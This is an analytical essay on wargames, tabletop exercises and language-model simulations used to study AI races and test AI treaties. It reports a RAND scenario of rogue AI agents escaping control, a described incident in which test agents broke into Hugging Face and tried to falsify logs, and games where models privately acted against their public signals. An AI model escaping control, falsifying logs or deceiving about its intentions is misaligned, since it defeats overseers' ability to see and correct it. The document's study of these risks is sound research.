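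Designers also settle some results before anyone plays. Breeze found no public game that simulated more than 30 days of war between the United States and China, and argues that such games underestimate how quickly both sides would use up their weapons. If the game stops after a month, players cannot discover that a longer war would exhaust their stocks.

Umpires can also decide outcomes during play. In Millennium Challenge, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded a force modelled on Iran or Iraq that sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in the first ten minutes. The umpire ruled that this would not have happened and refloated the ships, partly because real forces were waiting to carry out training that they could not do if their ships had sunk. He then restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won. Tecott notes that umpires sometimes steer a game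 to suit their own teaching or research goals without acknowledging it.

Van Riper's attack also has a weakness as a forecast, because he was playing to win and so looked for the most damaging move available. A real government might miss that move or fear the retaliation. A team that plays to win is useful for finding holes in a treaty, but it will probably cheat more cleverly, and perhaps more often, than the government it represents.

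Other players may want to please whoever runs the game. Green expected role-play to do well, which could have influenced the people he briefed. Armstrong replies that, in research on this effect, participants cared more about looking good than about helping the experimenter. But in a government game, wanting to look good may also distort play, because contradicting a general can have consequences after the game ends. The players in SIGMA II-65 ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, though there is no evidence that the junior officers held back.

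### Five games out of five

Suppose researchers run a treaty game five times, with new players each time, and nobody cheats in any of the games. This doesn't show that the treaty works. If *p* is the share of games in which nobody would cheat over thousands of runs, the chance of five such games in a row is *p*<sup>5</sup>.

| True share of honest games | Chance that four out of four are honest | Chance that five out of five are honest |
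| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 60% | 13% | 8% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% |
| 80% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% |

If players would cheat in three games out of ten, the researchers still have a 17% chance of seeing no cheating in five games. By a common statistical standard, they can rule out only the cheating rates that would make their result less than 5% likely. After five honest games, the true rate could still be as high as about 45%, and after four it could be 53%. They would need 59 honest games in a row to bring the limit down to 5%.

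Even 59 games would measure only how often players cheat in that game. If the script makes cheating look pointless, every group will reach the same result, and more runs will only repeat the designer's assumption. The consistency of the Sigma games is less reassuring because one agency produced them.

The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of Green's eight conflicts. By the same 5% standard, the method's true success rate could be as low as 53%, even if those eight conflicts are typical.

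### What one game can establish

A single game can show that an outcome is possible if its rules are realistic. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. People using unaided judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%, while 42% of the role-plays ended that way. The real contract was cancelled, so the most common role-play result, an agreement, was a wrong forecast. The role-plays still gave a very useful warning, which either side could have acted on without knowing whether the true chance of cancellation was 20% or 60%.

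One run can also expose a gap in a plan. Breeze recounts how, in April 1914, Russian officers played out an invasion of East Prussia. The team playing Germany held off one Russian army with a small force and moved the rest of its troops south to destroy the other. This worked because the two Russian armies could not coordinate across the lakes between them. The Russian commanders used much the same plan that August and lost more than 120,000 men at Tannenberg. They had reason to change the plan without knowing how likely the German move was, because the game had shown that the move was possible and that they had no way to counter it.

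Games are particularly good at revealing that two sides read a term differently, because each side has to act on its own reading. Green found an example by accident when he asked his five raters to compare the real outcome of the Euphrates dispute with the option he had marked as correct, that Syria would release water. One rater objected that the option implied enough water to meet Iraq's needs, which the real decision did not say. Iraq and Syria could have gone back to the brink of war over that difference. In an AI game, two teams might agree to stop "training" and discover a week later that one of them has kept adjusting a finished model, which it never thought of as training. The drafters can then define the word, even if the misunderstanding would rarely have occurred.

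## What have role-play exercises about an AI race found?

The published role-plays about an AI race take two forms. In some, teams play rival governments and companies over several imagined years, and can sign and break agreements. In others, one group plays a single government's senior officials for about two hours and advises on a crisis. Only the first form has players who can cooperate with their rivals or cheat them, and most of the published evidence about this behavior comes from one game, Intelligence Rising.

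### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first ran a role-play about an AI race in 2017, with hardly any rules. They gave it a fixed structure in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

A game typically has four teams and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Two teams play the American and Chinese governments. The other two play an American technology company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu.

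Each turn covers two years. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, but these can be almost anything, such as offering visas to AI researchers or blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's and can keep some moves secret.

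The facilitator then works out the results. Each team has a budget and scores for military, cyber and "soft" (roughly, diplomatic) power. These affect how well its actions go, and dice rolls determine much of the rest. When a team deploys the top-level AI, a die roll determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If the teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator can secretly ask each of them whether it will comply. The more work they put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat.

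The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game. Each listed what they remembered, and a fourth author, who had not facilitated, then led a session in which they grouped their answers. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all this, and warn that the facilitators' views are not independent because they regularly compared notes. They also give most of their results in words such as "usually" and "few", so readers cannot calculate a rate of cooperation or war.

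### How the races went

When research was public, the companies almost always advanced it as fast as they could. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until the last turns. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Players for the Chinese government and its technology company spent most of their turns at the same table planning moves together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Theft was common, and a team that had led for the whole game could lose its advantage in one late cyberattack.

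More than one team often reached the top-level AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system led to a bad outcome for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the world would survive 80% of the time with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three. A race can therefore end badly even if every team has done a fair amount of safety work.

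In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of these players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the same game.

This result may reflect the end of a game more than how companies behave. A team that waits on the final turn gives up its chance to win and gets nothing later in return. In Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated negotiations, a party also had the least reason for restraint in the last round. Real companies and governments don't know which round is the last, and they would have to live with a bad outcome.

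The designers also built much of the race into the rules. They made companies pull ahead and cause new problems unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to show players that such rapid progress was possible. Companies outpacing regulators is therefore close to an assumption of the game. Players had more freedom over whether to attack each other. In quite a few games, the side about to lose the race launched a cyber or military attack on the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

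These attacks made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI, because a government that is losing the race may see the winner's new system as a threat to its existence and feel justified in striking first. They now think a good outcome often depends on an agreement that whoever wins will leave the other side's government and values alone. But they recognize that a country with such a powerful system could break its promise. Enforcing the promise might require both countries to build technical limits into their AI and let each other check them, which would mean opening up their most sensitive national security projects.

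### How often players cooperated

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. In those games, at least one party usually defected, typically one with a lot of research capacity. Teams that tried to negotiate near the end rarely found terms that suited both governments. When they did sign a hurried agreement, defections often led to cyberattacks or fighting in the last minutes of the game.

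"At least one party usually defected" can be true even if each party usually complies. If four parties each comply 80% of the time, and decide independently, at least one of them defects in 59% of games. An agreement among four parties that collapses after a single violation therefore needs each of them to be very reliable. Negotiators could make violations less likely or write a treaty that survives one.

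The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed an agreement with strong verification. Groups that paused before anyone reached the most advanced level also often had better endings, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such a pause perhaps less realistic. Neither observation shows that treaties or pauses caused the good endings, because groups that trust each other may be more likely both to sign a treaty and to avoid a war. To separate these effects, the organisers would have to randomly assign some groups to start with a treaty already in force.

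The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI risk. In almost every game, at least one player advocated for AI safety. The facilitators suspect this may partly reflect players' personal views. If so, the games may overstate how much real leaders would cooperate.

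The players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and often as more predictable. Most of them came from Europe and the United States, so this is mainly evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. But they found that even American players were poor at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so the damage could come from what the players thought of Republicans.

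### The Singapore Agreement

One online game, run by Gruetzemacher, shows how an agreement could form and fail. It had five players, two for the United States and one each for China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher and three players, one each for the United States, China and Alphabet, later wrote accounts of it.

The American players wanted to stop research that made AI more capable and speed up research on safety. They began with a modest pledge to publish all safety results. During the talks, American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan, but the fighting soon ended because the negotiations depended on peace. After six years of game time, every team had accepted a much stronger deal, under which the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and nearly all capability research would stop. The teams called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel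 where they had negotiated it.

The agreement had no arbiter and gave governments no guaranteed means of oversight. It also applied only to the players' teams. The American players realised too late that companies controlled by the facilitator had not signed and were still advancing. Alphabet and Tencent tried to persuade those companies to stop, with limited success.

China had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. Under the rules, a team won outright if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a full round, and China was about to win this way. The Americans decided to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and began to develop human-level AI. Its player reasoned that somebody would build it eventually, and that Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most work on safety.

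Alphabet's player would have preferred to act in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked, so everyone saw the move. The United States had already used both its actions for the turn and could not intervene. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China's coalition still gained a decisive advantage in cyber power, spent years checking its own advanced AI, and got a good dice roll when it deployed the system. The game ended with Chinese communist rule over the world.

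The game differed from a real summit between Washington and Beijing in several ways, and its scoring caused some of this collapse. The Americans broke the agreement because they wanted to stop another team from winning on points, and the rules did not let everyone win together. One American player later regretted treating a Chinese win as almost as bad as everyone losing. He also said he had alternated between playing a plausible administration and an implausibly altruistic one. China's player had played before and expected the others, whom he knew from an AI safety programme, to be trusting.

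The agreement's weaknesses would matter under any scoring system. A real limit would be weak in the same way if it left out some of the companies able to break it, or if it relied on each government to report on its own leading company. The players also found that a government can be complicit in a violation without ordering it. The Americans permitted a small breach, and the company used that permission to commit a much larger one.

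### A cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND's Day After exercises are much shorter. They deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 people spend two hours acting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The group responds to the crisis in two turns, set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants don't need to prepare.

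*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

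Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in one run were current or former officials, while another run had one official and 11 analysts.

What the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it required of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
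| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | To back down |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join it |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | To cooperate closely and at once |

The participants saw that these responses were incompatible. If the president sent forces towards Taiwan in the first week, the United States would need urgent help in the second week from a government it had just threatened. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. In all four runs, participants also said it would help to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any such crisis.

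Participants asked who had attacked them, which is unsurprising because the script withheld the answer. The more useful finding is that a wrong first guess could ruin the response to the real problem. That is a good reason to set up a channel for exchanging evidence with the Chinese government before either side has committed itself. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show whether it would use such a channel or believe what it heard.

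The participants also asked for many new capabilities, including secure communications, backup systems for finance and food, and ways to counterattack a rogue AI. These requests are weaker evidence because nobody had to pay for anything or choose between them. Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view and plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. For example, quickly and reliably identifying the culprit for some groups but not others would show whether this information leads to better decisions. The four runs so far don't allow such a comparison, partly because the organisers adjusted the scenario between them.

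### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, nine months after RAND published these results, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Robot Insurgency had anticipated that AI agents might carry out a cyberattack that no government had ordered. Its participants had also worried that the government would have trouble seeing what an AI had done and would depend on information from the companies that ran the affected networks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, the kind of information investigators would need.

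The real attack, at Hugging Face, was much smaller than the one in RAND's scenario, and it came from an American company's own testing. In the scenario, the United States was a victim looking for a culprit abroad, and the briefings led participants to consider China, terrorists or an AI of unknown origin. Participants asked for the ability to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which would have been relevant at Hugging Face, but the scenario never made them responsible for the accident.

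An agreement faces harder questions when one of its members is responsible for the incident. Suppose agents escape from a test at an American company and reach computers in China. Washington would have to decide how soon to tell Beijing, how much to reveal about the model, and whether to admit that it doesn't yet know how far the agents have spread. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Under a treaty, the two governments might also disagree about whether a private company's failed test counts as a violation by the United States. An exercise on the new US–China incident channel could start with this situation, with a second team receiving the American call.

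The script's resemblance to the later attack is poor evidence that such exercises can forecast events. Smith and colleagues included a loss of control because it could be severe, not because the participants had predicted it. The exercise was useful because it made officials think about a kind of attack that later happened on a small scale.

### Beliefs about the prize

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second Day After scenario, Two Moonshots, which comes closer to an arms race. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

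Participants who were more worried about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American development. Those who prioritised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to bypass normal government procedures and to take steps that could destabilise relations with China.

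The disagreement is over what AGI would be worth to the country that built it first, which Gan's model of a pause represents as the payoff of an undetected breakout. The exercise shows that people with relevant experience can read the same briefing in the same room and still disagree. An American president who wanted an agreement might therefore have to settle this argument among his own advisers before negotiating with anyone else. The exercise provides no way to settle it, because its script did not specify what AGI would be worth.

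People may also act differently from how they talk in a discussion. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran crisis games with human players as a randomised trial, varying how advanced the rival country's AI was. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The games concerned military crises, not a race to build AGI, and the trial could have missed a small effect. But random assignment makes it a better test of cause and effect than anything in the Day After reports. The result is a reason not to assume that officials who talk a lot about a rival's AI will act very differently because of it.

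### Other crises, other countries

The largest published series of Day After exercises is about biology. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether it would be more effective to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

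This disagreement affects what an AI treaty should cover. A limit on computation restricts models, so it would do little for officials who think the answer is to find the terrorists. Nor would it do much about models that people already have. Early warning is useful whoever made the virus, and countries could share it without revealing anything about their AI programmes.

RAND has also run exercises in Europe, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. Some of these officials could be advising real ministers in a crisis, which gives the exercises an advantage over many of the others as rehearsals.

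RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND has run hundreds of these simulations. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover 20 of them. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes the exercises as a growing "empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. That base would be better if outsiders could see the notes from every run. RAND's analysts decide which parts of a discussion count as a key issue, and readers can't check how many participants agreed or what the others said.

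### Has anyone tested the text of a treaty?

Few of these exercises involve negotiating an agreement, and fewer still test one.

| Exercise | Runs described | People in each run | Who plays a rival government | What the players produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 | A separate team | Moves, deals and sometimes treaties |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 | Nobody | Advice to the president |
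| Two Moonshots | 6 | About 10 to 16 | Nobody | Advice to the president |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | About 12 | Nobody | Advice on the US response |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 | Nobody | A cabinet's response |

In the Day After exercises, participants work through a crisis. They can recommend an understanding with China, but they can't find out what China would ask for in return. Players in Intelligence Rising can write a treaty, but they have only a few hours to play through the whole race and many other things to attend to. The facilitator also decides how easy it is to cheat. Players who spend an action on "strong verification" get its benefit without saying who would inspect what, or how soon, so two treaties with very different inspection rules could have the same effect in the game.

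A student simulation in May 2026 came closer to a real negotiation. Its participants represented five nuclear powers and negotiated a treaty on the use of AI in nuclear command. It was the only exercise considered here whose main task was a treaty, but its subject was much narrower than a limit on AI development. None of these exercises had opposing teams try to operate, exploit and enforce a finished draft of an AI treaty.

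The players of the Singapore Agreement found one reason to do this. An early American draft would have banned China from hacking and reduced its cyber power by one point. The Americans then asked China's player to post an amended version, and he left that line out. The American negotiator was hurrying to finish before the turn ended and signed without noticing. China later used its cyber power against Alphabet, which the agreement did not forbid.

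## Can language models stand in for human negotiators?

Games with human players cost too much to repeat the dozens of times needed to measure how often players cheat. A language model, a program that writes text in response to text, could play a treaty game thousands of times at little cost, and the organisers could change a single clause between runs. But nobody has shown that a model's choices resemble a government's. In the published tests, those choices depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Models look more useful for suggesting moves and finding flaws in a draft treaty, because a person can check what they produce.

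### How a model plays a government

Suppose a treaty allows each country 100,000 advanced chips. The simulation program first sends the model a role prompt, which is a written instruction on whom to play, such as "You lead country B, which fears falling behind." It then describes the state of the world, including how many chips B has declared and what B knows about its rival. The model replies with a move, such as hiding 5,000 chips. To decide whether inspectors find the chips, the program might set a 30% chance of discovery and draw a random number, or it might ask a second model. It then adds the move and the result to a written record, which it includes in the prompt for the next turn.

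That record is usually the model's only memory of the game. If it covers just the last five turns, a promise broken in turn 1 cannot affect turn 10. The organisers set the 30% chance of detection themselves, so a thousand runs will reproduce it precisely without providing any evidence that it is right.

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used this method to simulate a nuclear crisis, with GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) as the players. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

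One model played President Alpha, a cautious leader with the larger nuclear arsenal, and the other played Premier Beta, an unpredictable leader with the larger army. Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly signalled its intentions and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Once both models had chosen, the software shifted territory towards the side with the more aggressive action. It also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

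Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This figure may be slightly too high, because he counts every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the higher options are only threats. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

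Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised the lower level of escalation it had chosen. Some of Payne's own footnotes nonetheless describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen full nuclear war, so even a game's designer can easily mistake the adjudicator's decision for the player's.

The models behaved very differently from one another. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves when it counts wins.

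| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Own games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | Actions that matched its signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but most of its higher-level actions were more aggressive than its signals. GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Its highest-level action was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and to threaten the opponent's cities or give something close to a final warning in games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure.

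### What the rules and the wording rewarded

Much of this escalation was good play under Payne's rules. The more aggressive side gained territory, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war in the same turn, so a player that launched alone could win. A real leader who did that would still fear retaliation, fallout and the judgement of survivors. The models' refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave in a game that rewarded compromise, and even weaker evidence about how governments would behave.

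The scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. One included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy their political system, and the models had instructions to consider all options. Even the scenarios without a deadline included warnings that backing down would lose them allies or invite further challenges.

The deadline effect is hard to interpret because the games with deadlines used different stories from those without. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because time was running out, because the story described a threat to the country's existence, or both. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate these explanations, although he thinks the consistency across scenarios points to the deadline. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them. Even a real deadline effect might come from the last turn being known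 in advance, which also seems to have made human players reckless in Intelligence Rising.

The role prompts also make the differences between models harder to interpret. Payne calls Gemini "the madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. But Premier Beta's profile already called him unpredictable and described his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated almost word for word. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in both roles. This is a good reason to think the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them behaves like an American president or a Soviet premier.

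### Reciting the rules and keeping score

Before interpreting any behaviour, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues checked whether a model could follow the game at all (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Payne had not reported such a check.

In their game, two companies race to develop AI. Each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe adds 1 point of progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Unsafe also earns 2.4 instead of 1.0 in that round if the rival plays Safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random. The company in the lead wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are tied. But a winner may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

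The table shows a worked example in which the rival always plays Safe, the race ends after five rounds and the maximum risk is 90%.

| Unsafe rounds played | Earnings without a setback | Chance of losing everything | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 (a tie) | 0% | 55 |
| 1 | 106 | 18% | 87 |
| 3 | 109 | 54% | 50 |
| 5 | 112 | 90% | 11 |

One Unsafe round is enough to win the prize, and further Unsafe rounds mostly add risk. A player that remembers only that Unsafe has a higher payoff in each round will average 11. To get 87, the player has to keep track of who is ahead and how many Unsafe rounds it has played, then weigh the prize against the risk.

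Pham and colleagues put 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. These were the shares it answered correctly:

| Task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score a finished race | 53% |
| Work out the current position | 37% |
| Update the position after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could recall the rules because they were in its prompt, but playing well requires applying them to a position that changes every round, and it mostly failed to do this. A record of the game would not reveal the failure, because Safe and Unsafe are both legal moves and a model that has lost track of the score will still choose one of them. An analyst could then mistake a miscount for a company's caution or recklessness.

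The same problem could easily affect a treaty simulation. A model might correctly state that its country may own up to 100,000 chips, then order another 5,000 without accounting for the 98,000 it has already declared. The simulation would record a violation, and the organisers might conclude that the treaty gives countries too strong a reason to cheat.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether choices stayed the same when only the presentation changed. They told the game through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, six changes of story altered the model's choices, in one case by 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter should not affect a government's decision to cheat, but it may have affected the model's. This result is only suggestive because the design did not fully separate the effect of the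 letters from other differences between runs.

These checks cover one small model. More capable models may do the arithmetic easily, but Pham and colleagues report no such checks for the seven models they later compared with people.

### How the models compared with people

The human data came from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han, in which people played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

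GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good substitute for people if only the average matters, but it may respond differently to a rival's moves. Pham and colleagues examined which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Both predictions were fairly weak, so the exact shares are not very reliable, but the difference is important because whether one side's violation leads the other to retaliate is one of the main things a treaty simulation has to get right. A model could match the human average while getting this wrong.

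People's play also varied much more than Claude Opus 5's. When a computer program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, people had produced all eleven and Claude Opus 5 only two. This weakens the main argument for using models, because thousands of runs won't reveal behaviour that the model never produces. More runs reduce the random error in an estimate of how often Claude Opus 5 plays Unsafe, but they don't reduce the difference between Claude Opus 5 and a person.

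Using several models would add variety, but the organisers would have to decide how much weight to give each. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 16% and 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano between 83% and 87%. Both models come from OpenAI, yet switching between them changed the rate of Unsafe play far more than adding competitors did. A comparison of two treaty clauses would mean little if the choice of model had a much larger effect than the choice of clause and could reverse which clause performed better.

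Role descriptions also had a large effect. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how often they played Unsafe. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models were assigned a risk attitude, whereas the people's own attitudes were measured. But anyone simulating an AI treaty has to describe the American and Chinese leaders somehow, and whether the simulated treaty survives may depend on whether the prompt calls one of them a risk-taker.

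### From "too aggressive" to "it depends"

The first widely cited results made models look too aggressive. According to Payne's summary of two 2024 studies, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were also very sensitive to the scenario's framing and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

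*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes another early comparison, with the opposite result. In a December 2023 game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, a human team and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately played the same committee of American officials. GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation, while the human team threatened force and used cyberattacks. The people playing China backed down against the human team but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when facing GPT-4. This was a single game, and the China players were Americans who were not fully isolated from the human team's discussions.

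Newer work makes it harder to call models in general hawks or doves. Payne's games ran for up to 40 turns, long enough for models to build and exploit a reputation, and the same model could be passive in one scenario and extremely aggressive in another. Pham and colleagues added comprehension checks and compared whole sequences of play, because similar averages might have hidden differences. Payne does see some stability, since his three models behaved much like earlier models from the same companies in a large prisoner's dilemma study. But the two OpenAI models played differently in the development race, so a company's next model may not play like its last one. A government that validated a simulation with one model would have to repeat the work when it switched to another.

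### Snow Globe

Some organisations already use models in games alongside people. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, built the program Snow Globe for this purpose and made its code public. Snow Globe can play allies or opponents, advise human players, introduce new events, judge the results of moves or run a whole game without people. Players can type any move they like, which older automated wargames generally did not allow.

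*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025. Six people worked on a response to an international crisis, each with an AI assistant. They could choose among assistants with different instructions, such as a "pacifist" that preferred the least aggressive option and an "aggressor" that preferred the most aggressive. They used the assistants to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

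With only six players, three-quarters almost certainly means three people out of four. The people who built the system and ran the game also wrote the article, and it doesn't report whether the suggestions were any good. Still, the claim is modest and plausible. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 likewise listed measures that the human team had missed, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if someone had raised them. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered, so it needed supervision.

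In early tests of Snow Globe, Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on In-Q-Tel's own computers, often turned to diplomatic negotiation even when its role called for something else. Payne's models, by contrast, never made a concession. An organiser who used only one of these systems might conclude that rivals naturally compromise or that they never do, depending on the model.

Brennan and colleagues see models' tendency to invent plausible details as a benefit, because an umpire in an open-ended game has to invent consequences. That is reasonable when the game is meant to train people or give them ideas, but invention is a serious problem when the invented detail is the result that matters. A model asked whether inspectors would find 5,000 hidden chips can write a convincing answer, but no field trial has measured how often they would.

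### The missing tests of treaty work

Little research has examined the use of models in diplomacy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five dealt with subjects such as military decisions, escalation and territorial disputes, and none focused mainly on negotiating a treaty. The screening may have missed some work because it relied mostly on titles and abstracts, and governments may have run secret tests.

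A 2026 competition between automated negotiators did not count towards the 12 because it tested general bargaining outside any international institution. Pozniak and Sania explain why such results may not carry over to diplomacy. Bargaining tests often score one or two things, such as price or whether the parties reached a deal. A government may care about security, the economy and re-election at once, and its officials may disagree about which comes first. Negotiators also build trust and trade concessions along the way, which can affect whether an agreement lasts, so a deal that a model reaches in ten messages does not show that two governments could reach or keep the same deal.

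Pozniak and Sania suggest testing models on narrower jobs, such as generating options, reviewing draft language and tracking compliance, with a person responsible for each decision. They propose comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. These proposals for future tests don't yet show that models do any of these jobs well.

### Finding loopholes and suggesting moves

Searching a draft treaty for loopholes suits a language model better than playing a head of state. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model might find that a developer could split the training into two runs of 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, starting the second from the system the first produced. The drafters can check whether the clause allows this by reading it, without having to believe that the model thinks like a Chinese official or know how likely anyone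 is to try it.

A model could also compare successive drafts. Even a program that only listed the differences between two versions would have caught the line on hacking that went missing from the Singapore Agreement. A language model could both find the missing line and explain what it would have prohibited.

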